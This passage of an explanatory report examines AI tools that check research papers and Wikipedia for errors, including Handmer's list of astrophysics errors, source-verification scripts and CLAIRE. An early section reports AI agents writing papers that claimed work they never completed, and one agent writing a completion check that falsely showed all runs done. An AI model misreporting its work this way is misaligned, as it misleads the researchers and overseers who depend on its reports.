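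Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones because they can contradict the rest of the paper. A researcher who changes a sample size in one paragraph may leave the old number in a table, and the checker then only has to compare the two numbers. An author who misunderstands a method will usually describe it the same way throughout, which leaves no contradiction to find.

### Faults that a manuscript does not reveal

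Some faults in a paper can't be detected from its text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, examined papers written by AI agents together with the code and logs behind them. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers.

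An AI judge graded every paper four times against criteria that the scientists had reviewed and edited. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the integrity check covers, for example, whether the reported values match recorded outputs and whether the method described is the one in the code. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this check. In 90 the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had never completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults, and none of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions.

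A paper failed the integrity check if it missed a single criterion, so the 114 papers that failed are not all frauds. But when Lee and colleagues required papers to meet only 90% of the criteria, 104 still failed. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and had the best score, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. Lee and colleagues didn't grade human-written papers in the same way. Those can have similar faults, which Iversen and colleagues found when they compared NeurIPS papers with their code.

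A checker that reads only the finished paper could miss most of these problems. It also couldn't check Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's hypothetical claim about Census data, because confirming whether the download happened would require a record of it.

The agents' checks on their own work were often weak too. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had accepted limited or contradictory evidence that its work was complete. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings each, but its launch program included only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion check that used that program's list of runs instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

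### Judging the worth of research

Peer reviewers also judge whether research matters, and planted errors can't test that judgment. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews written by well-paid experts. Editors and authors considered these human reviews unusually good, but the AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Other comparisons they cite had conflicting results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. But when two editors at a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from AI, they preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

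These studies rate the review itself, but a review can be thorough and useful without showing which of two projects deserves support. Baig, Joren and Benton tested that choice more directly in *TASTE* (August 2026), using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

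Guessing on 92 pairs would give between 37 and 55 right answers about 95% of the time. The best model's 60% is about 55 right answers, so it may have done little better than chance. The human estimate is equivalent to about 71 right answers.

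## The public list of 872 errors in astrophysics papers

Unlike planted errors, errors in real papers aren't known in advance, so someone has to judge whether each flag is correct. By early 2025, two projects were using language models to check published papers for errors. One reported its findings privately to the papers' authors, while the other posted flags that nobody had confirmed.

### Two forerunners

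The Black Spatula Project takes its name from a 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The study estimated that a person could take in 34,700 nanograms of one retardant a day and compared this with a US safety limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, the limit is 420,000 nanograms a day, but the researchers wrote 42,000. This made the estimated intake appear to be 83% of the limit instead of about 8%, and news outlets around the world warned people about black plastic spatulas. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) describes the mistaken result as above the safe limit, though it was below. It also reports that an AI model could have found the error in seconds, which is plausible because the error was in a single multiplication.

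Steve Newman started the project to find out how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which prompts work best. By the time of Nature's report, about eight developers and hundreds of volunteer advisers had checked around 500 papers. They had not published the errors and were contacting the affected authors directly. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* gives a cost of between 15 cents and several dollars per paper and a false alarm rate of about 10%. That rate could mean that one flag in ten was wrong, which is a precision of 90%, or that the checker flagged one sound paper in ten.

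YesNoError, which the AI entrepreneur Matt Schlicht founded after seeing Black Spatula, was far larger, analysing more than 37,000 papers in two months. At Black Spatula's lowest price, that would have cost about $5,500. Several AI agents read each paper in parallel, and a language model merges their findings. Each agent is trained on artificial examples to look for certain kinds of error. YesNoError posted the flagged papers on its website, although people had yet to verify many of the flags.

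Newman told Nature that finding experts to check the output was Black Spatula's biggest bottleneck. YesNoError planned to pay for this work through ResearchHub, a platform that rewards reviewers in cryptocurrency. Payment might attract reviewers, but YesNoError also raised its own funds by issuing a cryptocurrency, which creates a conflict of interest. Holders of the currency gain when the project attracts attention, and a long list of errors probably attracts more attention than a short list of confirmed ones. If holders could also choose which papers the tool scanned, their interests would affect which authors had to respond to reported errors.

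Both project teams hoped that authors would run the tools before submitting a paper and that journals would run them before publishing it. False flags do little harm at that stage, unlike in public reports such as statcheck's on PubPeer.

### From 150,000 papers to 659

In November 2026, Casey Handmer, a physicist by training who runs a synthetic-fuel company, published a website listing 872 "major errors" that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had found in astrophysics papers. His post about it on X, which spread widely, described indexing about 150,000 papers, auditing 50,000, and finding nearly 1,000 major errors, most still uncorrected. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers at a research institute for AI and cosmology, responded in a blog post. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) separates the audit into stages that Handmer's announcement combined.

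| Stage | Papers | What the audit did |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | about 150,000 | Catalogued the papers |
| Screening | 50,269 | Looked for paper-mill language, leftover chatbot text, text shared between papers, retractions, and forgotten "TODO" notes |
| Detailed reading | 659 | Looked for errors in the science, in the 200 most-cited papers and then in 459 more |

The screening could catch plagiarised papers and those from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research, but it could not catch wrong equations, and it found very little. All 872 errors came from the detailed reading of 659 papers, equal to 1.3% of the number screened and 0.4% of the number indexed. The list would be the same if Handmer had indexed more papers but read the same ones in detail.

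The larger numbers make the audit look more thorough than it was and the error rate look lower. Dividing 872 errors by 50,000 papers gives fewer than two errors per hundred papers, while dividing by 659 gives 1.3 major errors per paper. Those 659 papers include the 200 most-cited in the collection.

That rate is high enough to raise doubts about the word "major". In *To Err Is Human*, GPT-5 found at least one potentially substantive mistake in only about 27% of machine-learning papers. Astrophysics papers could have more serious errors, or Claude could have read more closely than GPT-5 did. But the audit may also have counted as major errors many points that another checker would call minor or an expert would not call errors at all.

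Neither rate applies to astrophysics as a whole. The most-cited papers are a reasonable place to look first, because other work depends on them, but they aren't typical. Other astronomers have had more time and reason to question them, so a model trained on the later literature can draw on more published criticism.

### How much oxygen is in a galaxy?

Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few entries for papers Torrey already knew. The first entry on the list is about a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on how galaxies build up heavy elements.

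Heavier galaxies tend to contain a larger proportion of elements such as oxygen, which stars make and then scatter into the surrounding gas. Astronomers call this the mass-metallicity relation, because they count every element heavier than helium as a metal. The relation changes over time, since galaxies in the early universe had produced less oxygen. Ma and colleagues simulated galaxies and reported that the relation in their simulations changed in the same way as in observations.

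Observing the relation is difficult because astronomers usually can't measure a distant galaxy's oxygen directly. They measure the brightness of certain colours in its light and convert it into an amount of oxygen with a formula called a calibration. Different calibrations can give quite different amounts for the same galaxy. If astronomers use one calibration for nearby galaxies and another that gives half as much oxygen for distant ones, oxygen will seem to have doubled over time even if it never changed. According to the entry, Claude objected that the simulations agreed with the observations only because the paper mixed calibrations for galaxies at different distances, and therefore from different periods.

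Torrey thought the claim that "simulations match observations" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so the paper contained no error. The entry also offers a corrected version of the claim, which Torrey found barely readable and not a full sentence. The correction relies heavily on a single calibration, PP04, but astronomers generally avoid relying on any one calibration because each has known uncertainties. Replacing the paper's claim with Claude's correction might therefore have made the record worse.

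Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, having co-written one of the later papers that the list marks with a green dot as critical of the disputed claim. Mixed calibrations are a real concern, and a referee could fairly have asked Ma and colleagues to discuss them. But that would make the entry a comment on how strongly the paper words its conclusion, a much less serious charge than a major error.

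### Does the momentum add up?

Entry 4 concerns a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on simulating supernovae, the explosions of massive stars. The paper gives a method for dividing an explosion's momentum among the surrounding parcels of gas. An explosion pushes gas outwards in all directions, and the pushes should cancel, because a star at rest can't send the whole cloud drifting to one side when it explodes. The entry's title refers to the paper's claim of "exact momentum conservation", meaning that the pushes cancel exactly under this method.

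A galaxy simulation is too coarse to follow the first stage of the explosion, when hot gas expands and pushes harder and harder on its surroundings. Programmers make up for this with a "sub-grid" boost, which multiplies each push by the amount it should have grown. Claude objected that the method calculates this boost separately for each neighbouring parcel of gas, which breaks the exact balance.

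Suppose two parcels on opposite sides of the star receive opposite pushes of 10 units each, which cancel. If the program then triples one push and doubles the other, the parcels receive 30 and 20 units, leaving 10 units of net momentum with no physical source.

The arithmetic behind the objection is correct if the boosts differ, but the paper may still be right. The word "exact" might apply only to the sharing-out before the boost, or the program might restore the balance in a later step. The imbalance could also be too small to affect any galaxy. Someone who knows the code could settle much of this by running a single explosion and adding up the momentum. No such test exists for entry 1, where the dispute is about how much agreement justifies the word "match".

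This difference makes the astrophysics entries slower to check than the counterexamples, which Castillo-Ramirez could confirm in minutes. The reader has to know which methods specialists trust and how they understand a paper's wording. An entry that is hard to read, like the correction in entry 1, takes even longer.

### What a few entries can show

Durrett concludes that many of the listed errors are the AI's own mistakes. Torrey's reading supports this for particular entries but can't establish a rate for the list, because Torrey examined only a few of the 872 and chose them by familiarity, not at random. Even if two randomly chosen entries were both false, the list's precision could still be as high as 78%, since at that precision two random entries would both be false about one time in twenty.

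Entries 1 and 4 appear near the top of the list, where many readers will start. Mistakes there would be a worse sign for the rest of the list than mistakes elsewhere only if Handmer put the most serious or best-supported findings first.

A random sample would answer the question much better. If experts judged 100 randomly chosen entries and found 60 to be real errors, precision for the whole list would be 60%, give or take about nine percentage points. The experts would also have to record how serious each error was, since an entry could correctly identify a small slip that doesn't belong on a list of major errors.

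The disputed entries are also weak evidence that AI models are bad at physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers rechecked model answers on six physics benchmarks. They traced most of the audited answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong to faults in the official solution, the automatic grading or the wording of the question, rather than to failures of physics reasoning. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. On a third, it solved 51 of the 54 remaining problems at least once in four attempts.

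So when a strong model disagrees with the published answer to a physics problem, the published answer may well be wrong, which gives some reason to expect real errors among the 872. But Sous tested problems that have one checkable final answer, and experts removed or repaired the ambiguous questions before calculating the new scores, which nobody can do to a published paper. A model can calculate answers very well and still judge poorly whether "match" is too strong a word.

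### Who pays for a false flag

Durrett's sharpest complaint is that a project meant to have AI fix people's errors left people spending their time fixing the AI's. The time this takes depends on what fraction of the listed errors are real and how thoroughly people respond to the list, and neither is known. An example with assumed figures shows the scale.

Suppose the detailed reading cost $5 per paper, towards the upper end of Black Spatula's range. Reading 659 papers would then have cost about $3,300, or less than $4 per listed error. Suppose also that an expert needs one hour to judge an entry and, if it is false, three more to write a public refutation with evidence.

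| Precision | Real errors | False entries | Hours spent judging | Hours spent refuting | Hours per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 785 | 87 | 872 | 261 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 523 | 349 | 872 | 1,047 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 262 | 610 | 872 | 1,830 | 10.3 |

Judging the entries takes the same time in every row, because someone has to check each entry to find out whether it is false. At 60% precision, the work would take 1,919 hours, or about a year full-time. At $100 an hour, it would cost nearly 60 times as much as the audit.

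These assumptions may be too pessimistic. Durrett writes that experts spotted the mistakes quickly. If judging takes ten minutes and a short reply another twenty, the total at 60% precision falls to about 260 hours, or $26,000, which is still eight times the cost of the audit.

The list could be worth the time scientists spend answering it. At 60% precision and the slower pace, it would benefit research overall if each real error, once known, saved other scientists more than 3.7 hours of work. A serious mistake in a paper that hundreds of others cite could easily waste more time than that. But the benefit goes mostly to people other than the authors and specialists, such as Torrey, who do the answering. Some authors can also have more to answer than others. Hopkins, for example, is an author of both papers described above.

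Most entries will probably get no detailed reply, because no one has to write one. This saves authors time but leaves the false entries online. A reader of an unanswered entry can't tell whether the authors have no answer or haven't bothered to give one, and a checker that searches the web could later find the entry and treat it as evidence against the paper.

If the publisher had experts judge the entries before publishing the list, the judging would still take 872 hours and cost $87,200 under the slower assumptions. But the 349 false entries would never appear, so nobody would spend 1,047 hours refuting them. Judging a random sample of 100 entries would cost $10,000 and would at least let the publisher print an estimated precision at the top of the page. Either option would cost more than the audit itself, and the publisher would have to pay for it.

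## Checking whether Wikipedia's sources support its sentences

Judging an entry on Handmer's list can take an expert, because it means deciding whether a paper's science is right. Wikipedia's rules call for an easier check, which is whether the source cited after a sentence contains what the sentence states. Volunteer editors have built language-model tools that try to do this check, and researchers have used similar models to estimate how much of Wikipedia would pass it.

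### True sentences can fail and false ones can pass

Wikipedia's *verifiability* rule requires that readers be able to confirm a statement in a published reliable source. Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to edit the encyclopedia, explains in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that this means a reader who follows a citation should find the claim in the source.

Suppose a zinc trial found 30% fewer colds. If a Wikipedia sentence reports this result correctly but cites a hospital newsletter that never mentions the trial, a source check would flag it, because Wikipedia requires the cited source to support the sentence. The check would pass a sentence that wrongly reports a 50% reduction if it cites a newspaper that made the same mistake.

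The rule also requires the source to be reliable, which a source check doesn't test. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia had identified more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites with largely AI-generated content. Wikipedia found the references using a list of about 20,000 such sites compiled by the French news outlet Next. A lookup like those for retracted papers therefore worked where reading the source would not have helped. Volunteers are spending December cleaning up references to 31 of the sites, one for each day.

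### How much of Wikipedia its sources support

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) report the largest measurement, which covers 1,485 English-language biographies. They chose biographies because these tend to contain many simple, uncontroversial facts.

A Wikipedia article opens with a summary, called the lead, which often has no citations because it should only repeat claims from the body. Walden and colleagues therefore compared claims in the lead with the body, and claims in the body with the web pages cited for them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini split the sentences into nearly 50,000 lead claims and 100,000 body claims. For each claim, it chose up to three sentences of evidence and scored the support from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Claims that scored 0 or lower counted as unsupported.

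By this measure, the body failed to support 19.3% of lead claims, and the cited pages failed to support 26.5% of body claims.

Many of these claims are probably true, and some have a source. Lead sections often gave dates and places of birth or death that appeared nowhere else in the article. The body of many articles relies on printed books and paywalled pages, which the study left out. If a sentence cites a book for a politician's childhood and a news site for her election, the model gets only the news site and marks the claim about her childhood as unsupported. Editors also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, so the source for a sentence may be attached to a different sentence.

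The 26.5% may be too low because the study skipped body sentences without citations. Walden and colleagues suspect that support would be lower across all the sentences that should have a citation.

The model's judgement is also open to doubt. Before the main run, three of the researchers labelled 160 body claims, with two people judging each claim. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Adding GPT-4o-mini's labels raised it to 0.65, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But the researchers had used the same 160 claims to choose the model's instructions, which probably made its agreement higher than it would be on new claims, and agreement between people was itself only modest. People often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. For example, they might disagree about whether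 a source stating that a painter worked in Paris for most of the 1920s supports the claim that she lived there.

Evidence can also be hard to find within a source. When a body claim needed several supporting sentences, those sentences were on average 8.7 sentences apart. The best search method that Walden and colleagues tried ranked 76% of the evidence from a single source among its top five sentences, but did much worse when a claim needed two or three. A checker that reads only the best-matching passage of a long document will therefore report some supported claims as unsupported.

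### SIDE and its replacement citations

An earlier system, SIDE, tried to repair citations as well as judge them. Petroni and colleagues first described it in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022) and published the finished study in 2023. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, they trained it on the references in featured articles, the roughly 8,000 articles that editors consider Wikipedia's best. SIDE ranked citations by how likely they were to fail to support their sentences, then searched the web for pages that would support those sentences better.

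Scientific American reported that when SIDE was tested on featured articles it had not seen, nearly half of its first choices were sources the articles already cited. When Wikipedia users compared SIDE's suggestions with the existing citations, 21% preferred SIDE's, 10% preferred the existing one and 39% had no preference. The University of Edinburgh instead says the last group preferred neither citation. The difference matters because users who reject both citations still have to look for a source, while those who find both equally good do not.

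Among the 10% of citations that SIDE ranked as most doubtful, people preferred its suggested citation to the original 70% of the time. IT World Canada's *AI improves Wikipedia citations by 70%* left out that condition and applied the figure to SIDE's suggestions in general. A sentence that repeated the article's claim and cited the original study would fail a source check.

### A button beside the footnote

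Editors in 2026 use tools to check citations but make the repairs themselves. *AI Source Verification*, by the volunteer editor Alaexis, describes a script that adds a "Verify" tab to Wikipedia pages. The editor opens the tab, clicks a footnote and chooses a language model, such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or a free open-source one. The script downloads the source and sends it to the model with the claim. The model returns a verdict of supported, partially supported or not supported, with an explanation.

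The script can't download sources that are offline or behind a paywall, though an editor who has the text can paste it in. It also has limited support for PDF files and may work poorly when several footnotes support different parts of one sentence.

In Alaexis's own tests, the script caught about 70% of the citations that didn't support their claims and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of the good ones. Alaexis warns that most flags will still be false positives, since most citations are good. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 citations if the script wrongly flags 15% of good ones, the upper limit.

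| Share of citations that fail | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 147 | 9% |
| 5% | 35 | 143 | 20% |
| 26.5% | 186 | 110 | 63% |

The first two rows use the range Alaexis found, a genuine problem in roughly one in every 20 to 50 references. The last row uses the rate that Walden and colleagues measured for body claims. Walden and colleagues split each sentence and counted every unsupported piece, while Alaexis counted problems per reference and may have ignored missing details that did not affect accuracy. The script would be far more precise for an editor who considers every unsupported detail worth fixing than for one who cares only about clear errors.

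The accuracy figures may also rest on few examples. A comment in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, a page in the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, mentions a collection of about 100 checks. Another comment there gives the same test results but calls the 70% "specificity", which normally means the share of good citations that a checker leaves alone. That would mean the script wrongly flags 30% of good citations, which contradicts the 15% in the same sentence. The script's own page is clearer, so the 70% is almost certainly recall.

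Alaexis's page describes the commercial models as significantly better than the free one, but the Phabricator comments describe open models as only slightly worse. An earlier script by Phlsph7, described in *Source Verification AI Assistant*, is more cautious. The editor pastes in the source, and the script quotes the sentences that seem to support the claim. It can quote the wrong sentences or miss the right ones, but a reader can judge a quotation faster than a verdict alone.

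These flags do less harm than those on the astrophysics list, because only the editor who asked for the verdict sees it, and that editor can open the source before changing anything. But the editor may lack the experience to judge the verdict. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites research in which AI tools made complex editing tasks easier to start, but editors still had to evaluate the output. Newcomers often had to do this before they had learned Wikipedia's norms.

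A proposal quoted on the Phabricator page would make the flags public. A bot would go through whole articles, compare each sentence with its sources, and tag any sentence it classified as unsupported. At the error rates in the table's second row, four in five tags would be wrong, and thousands of readers might see a wrong tag before an editor removed it.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation runs and plans

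The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia, has not deployed a source check of its own, and the Phabricator page is an open task to develop one. Contributors there think it would need a specialised model, and one suggests starting with 20 to 50 good citations and as many bad ones, to see how often the software can download the sources. In July 2026, Wiki Education was still looking for a way to check claims against their sources across Wikipedia.

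The Foundation does run a model that looks for missing citations. As of September 2025, more than 550,000 English articles contained at least one sentence that editors had marked "citation needed". Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, trained a small language model to predict which uncited sentences need a source. It then calculates a score for the whole article:

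reference need = uncited sentences that need a source / (cited sentences + uncited sentences that need a source)

Suppose an article has 30 cited sentences and 20 uncited ones, and the model flags 10 of the uncited ones as needing a source. The article would score 10 out of 40, or 25%. The model treats every existing citation as correct, so the score would be the same if all 30 citations led to irrelevant pages. An editor could improve the score by adding bad citations to the ten flagged sentences.

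Speed and cost partly explain this design. Wikipedia receives about six edits per second, and the Foundation wanted each prediction within half a second on ordinary processors. A source check also has to download the cited page and find the relevant passage, which takes longer and fails when the website blocks the request.

### Facts that contradict each other

CLAIRE, a system from Stanford University, checks Wikipedia against itself instead of against outside sources. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier. He received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another Wikipedia article dates it to 1492, the year he was born. An ordinary fact-checker might stop at the first passage that supports the 1515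 date, but CLAIRE keeps searching for one that contradicts it.

The system starts with one fact, searches Wikipedia for related passages and decides what to search for next, for up to ten steps. It can also look up whether two similar names refer to the same person or use a language model to explain a technical term. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how likely the fact is to contradict something else in Wikipedia.

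Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from the November 2024 version of English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 contradicted another statement, a precision of 52%. With so few flags, the true precision could be anywhere from about 37% to 67%. The confirmed cases are 3.3% of the sample, which the researchers treat as a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed others. Allowing for sampling error, they estimate that 1.6% to 5.0% of all facts in English Wikipedia, or roughly 38 million to 122 million, are inconsistent in ways CLAIRE can find.

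CLAIRE has higher precision than the source-check script at similar base rates because it raises fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged only 21 of the other 677 facts (3%), while the script wrongly flagged up to 15% of good citations. Many of CLAIRE's mistakes involved two people or places with the same name. It also flagged numbers that differed only by rounding, and treated "DoriMusu 1" and "Dreams 1", the Japanese and English titles of one album, as a contradiction.

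CLAIRE can't identify which of two conflicting statements is wrong, just as with conflicts inside a single paper. Sometimes neither is wrong, because two historians disagree and Wikipedia is right to report both views. CLAIRE also misses errors that every article repeats.

To compare CLAIRE with simpler methods, Semnani and colleagues built a test set of 955 facts, about a third of them inconsistent. More than half of the inconsistencies were numerical, and many of these involved numbers, often years, that differed by one. On the test portion, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1%, meaning that it would score a random inconsistent fact higher than a random consistent one about three times in four. Guessing would score 50%. A simpler method, which searches once and then has a model judge the fact, reached 73.0%.

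CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the test facts correctly, while labelling every fact consistent would have scored 59.0%. The test is harder than ordinary use because the researchers kept only facts for which a first search found a possible contradiction. However, the people who labelled the facts worked from CLAIRE's findings, so they could have missed the same contradictions it did.

CLAIRE helped people more than these scores suggest. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes searching one article for contradictions with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes searching another without it, when they could use search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight reported greater confidence when using it. However, the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. In a typical article, editors would find fewer and spend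 more time dismissing false flags.

These contradictions also affect tests of other fact-checking systems, which often use claims labelled with evidence from Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in one such collection, FEVEROUS, contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. A system that found the contradicting article could give a reasonable verdict and still be marked wrong.

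### Real sources that don't contain the claim

Chatbots make source checks more important because they can write a convincing sentence and cite a real source that doesn't support it. Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who find and repair AI-written text, found an example in an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. An AI-written passage cited German and French sources that exist but are off topic, and the French one is about a different organism (林, 2026, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*).

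The most detailed count comes from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). The organisation runs courses and programmes that it says bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. It ran 3,078 new articles by its participants through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand.

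Wiki Education expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles contained them. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that they cited a real, relevant-looking source for information it did not contain. Wiki Education reported that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles. Checking only whether the cited sources exist would therefore have missed most of the problem.

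Readers objected on the forum Hacker News, where ColinWright (2026) had posted a link to the findings. One asked for the baseline, since citations that don't support their sentences have always been common on Wikipedia and the staff had checked only flagged articles. Another had corrected an old example of such a citation in the article on the Weierstrass function, a curve with no smooth point. The article cited a source as calling the function an outrage, but the source was describing how people would once have considered it. A third suggested that Pangram might detect only the worst AI-written articles.

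The first objection considerably weakens the two-thirds figure. If 26.5% of claims in ordinary biographies are unsupported and the failures are independent, an article with ten cited claims has a 95% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Failures probably cluster in badly written articles, which would lower that chance, but many human-written articles would still contain one. The objection is weaker against the finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles, because that failure rate is far above 26.5%. Wiki Education could settle this by having staff check a random sample of unflagged articles without knowing which ones Pangram had flagged.

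The third objection remains open. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses. But its staff and instructors have continued to see the same pattern. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), chief technology officer Sage Ross says current chatbots can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down".

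The organisation now uses Pangram to decide which text needs a source check. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the person who added it to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the person can do this, the text may return. The contributor therefore does most of the checking. The share of student work that Pangram flags has fallen since these measures began, from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%.

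### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a stricter rule on AI-generated text after reports about such text had overwhelmed them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The earlier rule had only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

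The guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, prohibits using these models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, subject to separate rules. Within a week, the first exception had been narrowed to "basic copyedits", according to the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

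Both exceptions can cause the failures the ban is meant to prevent. According to the guideline, a model asked to improve a sentence may change its meaning so that the source no longer supports it. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes an organisation that instructed contractors to translate articles by pasting them into chatbots. Wiki Education discourages both uses.

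The ban covers writing, so editors can still use AI to check existing text. German Wikipedia, which adopted its own ban in February, explicitly allows AI-assisted error detection, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

English Wikipedia also limits what editors may do with a detector's flag. The guideline requires more than stylistic signs before anyone imposes sanctions, because some people write like a language model. A high detector score is also not a valid reason for speedy deletion, in which an administrator removes a page without the usual discussion. Editors have to check whether the text complies with the content rules, which requires reading the sources.

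### Sources a checker cannot read

Most of these tools work best on free web pages in widely used languages, so they can't check all of Wikipedia equally well. SIDE could suggest only web pages. Walden and colleagues excluded books and paywalled articles, and Alaexis's script needs a person to supply them. Web pages are also getting harder to access, according to a commenter on Phabricator, who warns that more sites now block automated requests and that some have begun to block the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old pages.

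If a tool cannot read a sentence's source and reports the sentence as unsupported, it penalises editors for citing books. An editor who wants to clear the flag may replace a good history book with a weaker web page that passes the check. If the tool skips the sentence instead, nobody checks it, even when a chatbot wrote it and cited a real book that does not support it. The proposed bot would have a separate label for unavailable sources, which avoids the first problem and at least makes the unchecked sentences visible.

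Open-access papers were 15% more likely to be cited on Wikipedia than comparable papers behind a paywall, according to a study summarised in The Signpost's *Wikipedia-grounded chatbot "outperforms all baselines" on factual accuracy* (2023). Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who teaches with Wikipedia, told the Wiki Education panel that chatbots also favour free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. If AI tools help choose sources and then check them, both steps could make Wikipedia rely more on free sources. No one has yet measured whether source checks are changing what editors cite.

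Language also matters, because the available training data and citation habits differ between editions. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and the Foundation's model for missing citations was trained on data from five and tested on ten. It learns from featured articles, of which English has 6,508 and Japanese only 92. In most of the ten languages, about half the sentences in a typical featured article have a citation, but in German the figure is 23%, because German articles often list their literature at the end. A source check that starts from a footnote would have nothing to compare with most of those German sentences, even if the listed books support them all.

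There is less evidence on how inconsistency varies by subject. Semnani and colleagues report rates of 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. Both are well above their overall rate of 3.3%, so the subject rates probably measure something different, and the sample contained only 23 confirmed cases across all subjects. History may well contain more contradictions, since it has many dates and disputed accounts. Much of its evidence is also in books that the source-check tools cannot open.

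## Community Notes written by AI and rated by people

In Community Notes, a program on the social media platform X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to all readers only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The decision is therefore made by a crowd, whereas a Wikipedia editor who runs a source check decides alone what to do with the result. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, and by June 2026 these systems were writing more than half of the notes that readers saw.

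An AI-written note flags a claim and explains why, and people review the note by rating it. They do this before the note is published, unlike with the astrophysics list or the statcheck reports on PubPeer. How much protection this review gives depends partly on whether ordinary people can judge claims they haven't researched.

### Can a crowd check facts?

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) compared the judgments of laypeople and professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had selected for fact-checking. The 1,128 Americans they recruited online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

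The professionals often disagreed. All three chose the same label, such as "true" or "misleading", for only 49% of the articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average rating from a politically balanced group of eight laypeople who were told each article's publisher had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66.

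This comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three professionals' ratings is easier to match than any one professional's. A fourth professional whose ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each of the others' would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. Even without doing any research, the crowd therefore came close to matching a professional, but it probably didn't surpass one.

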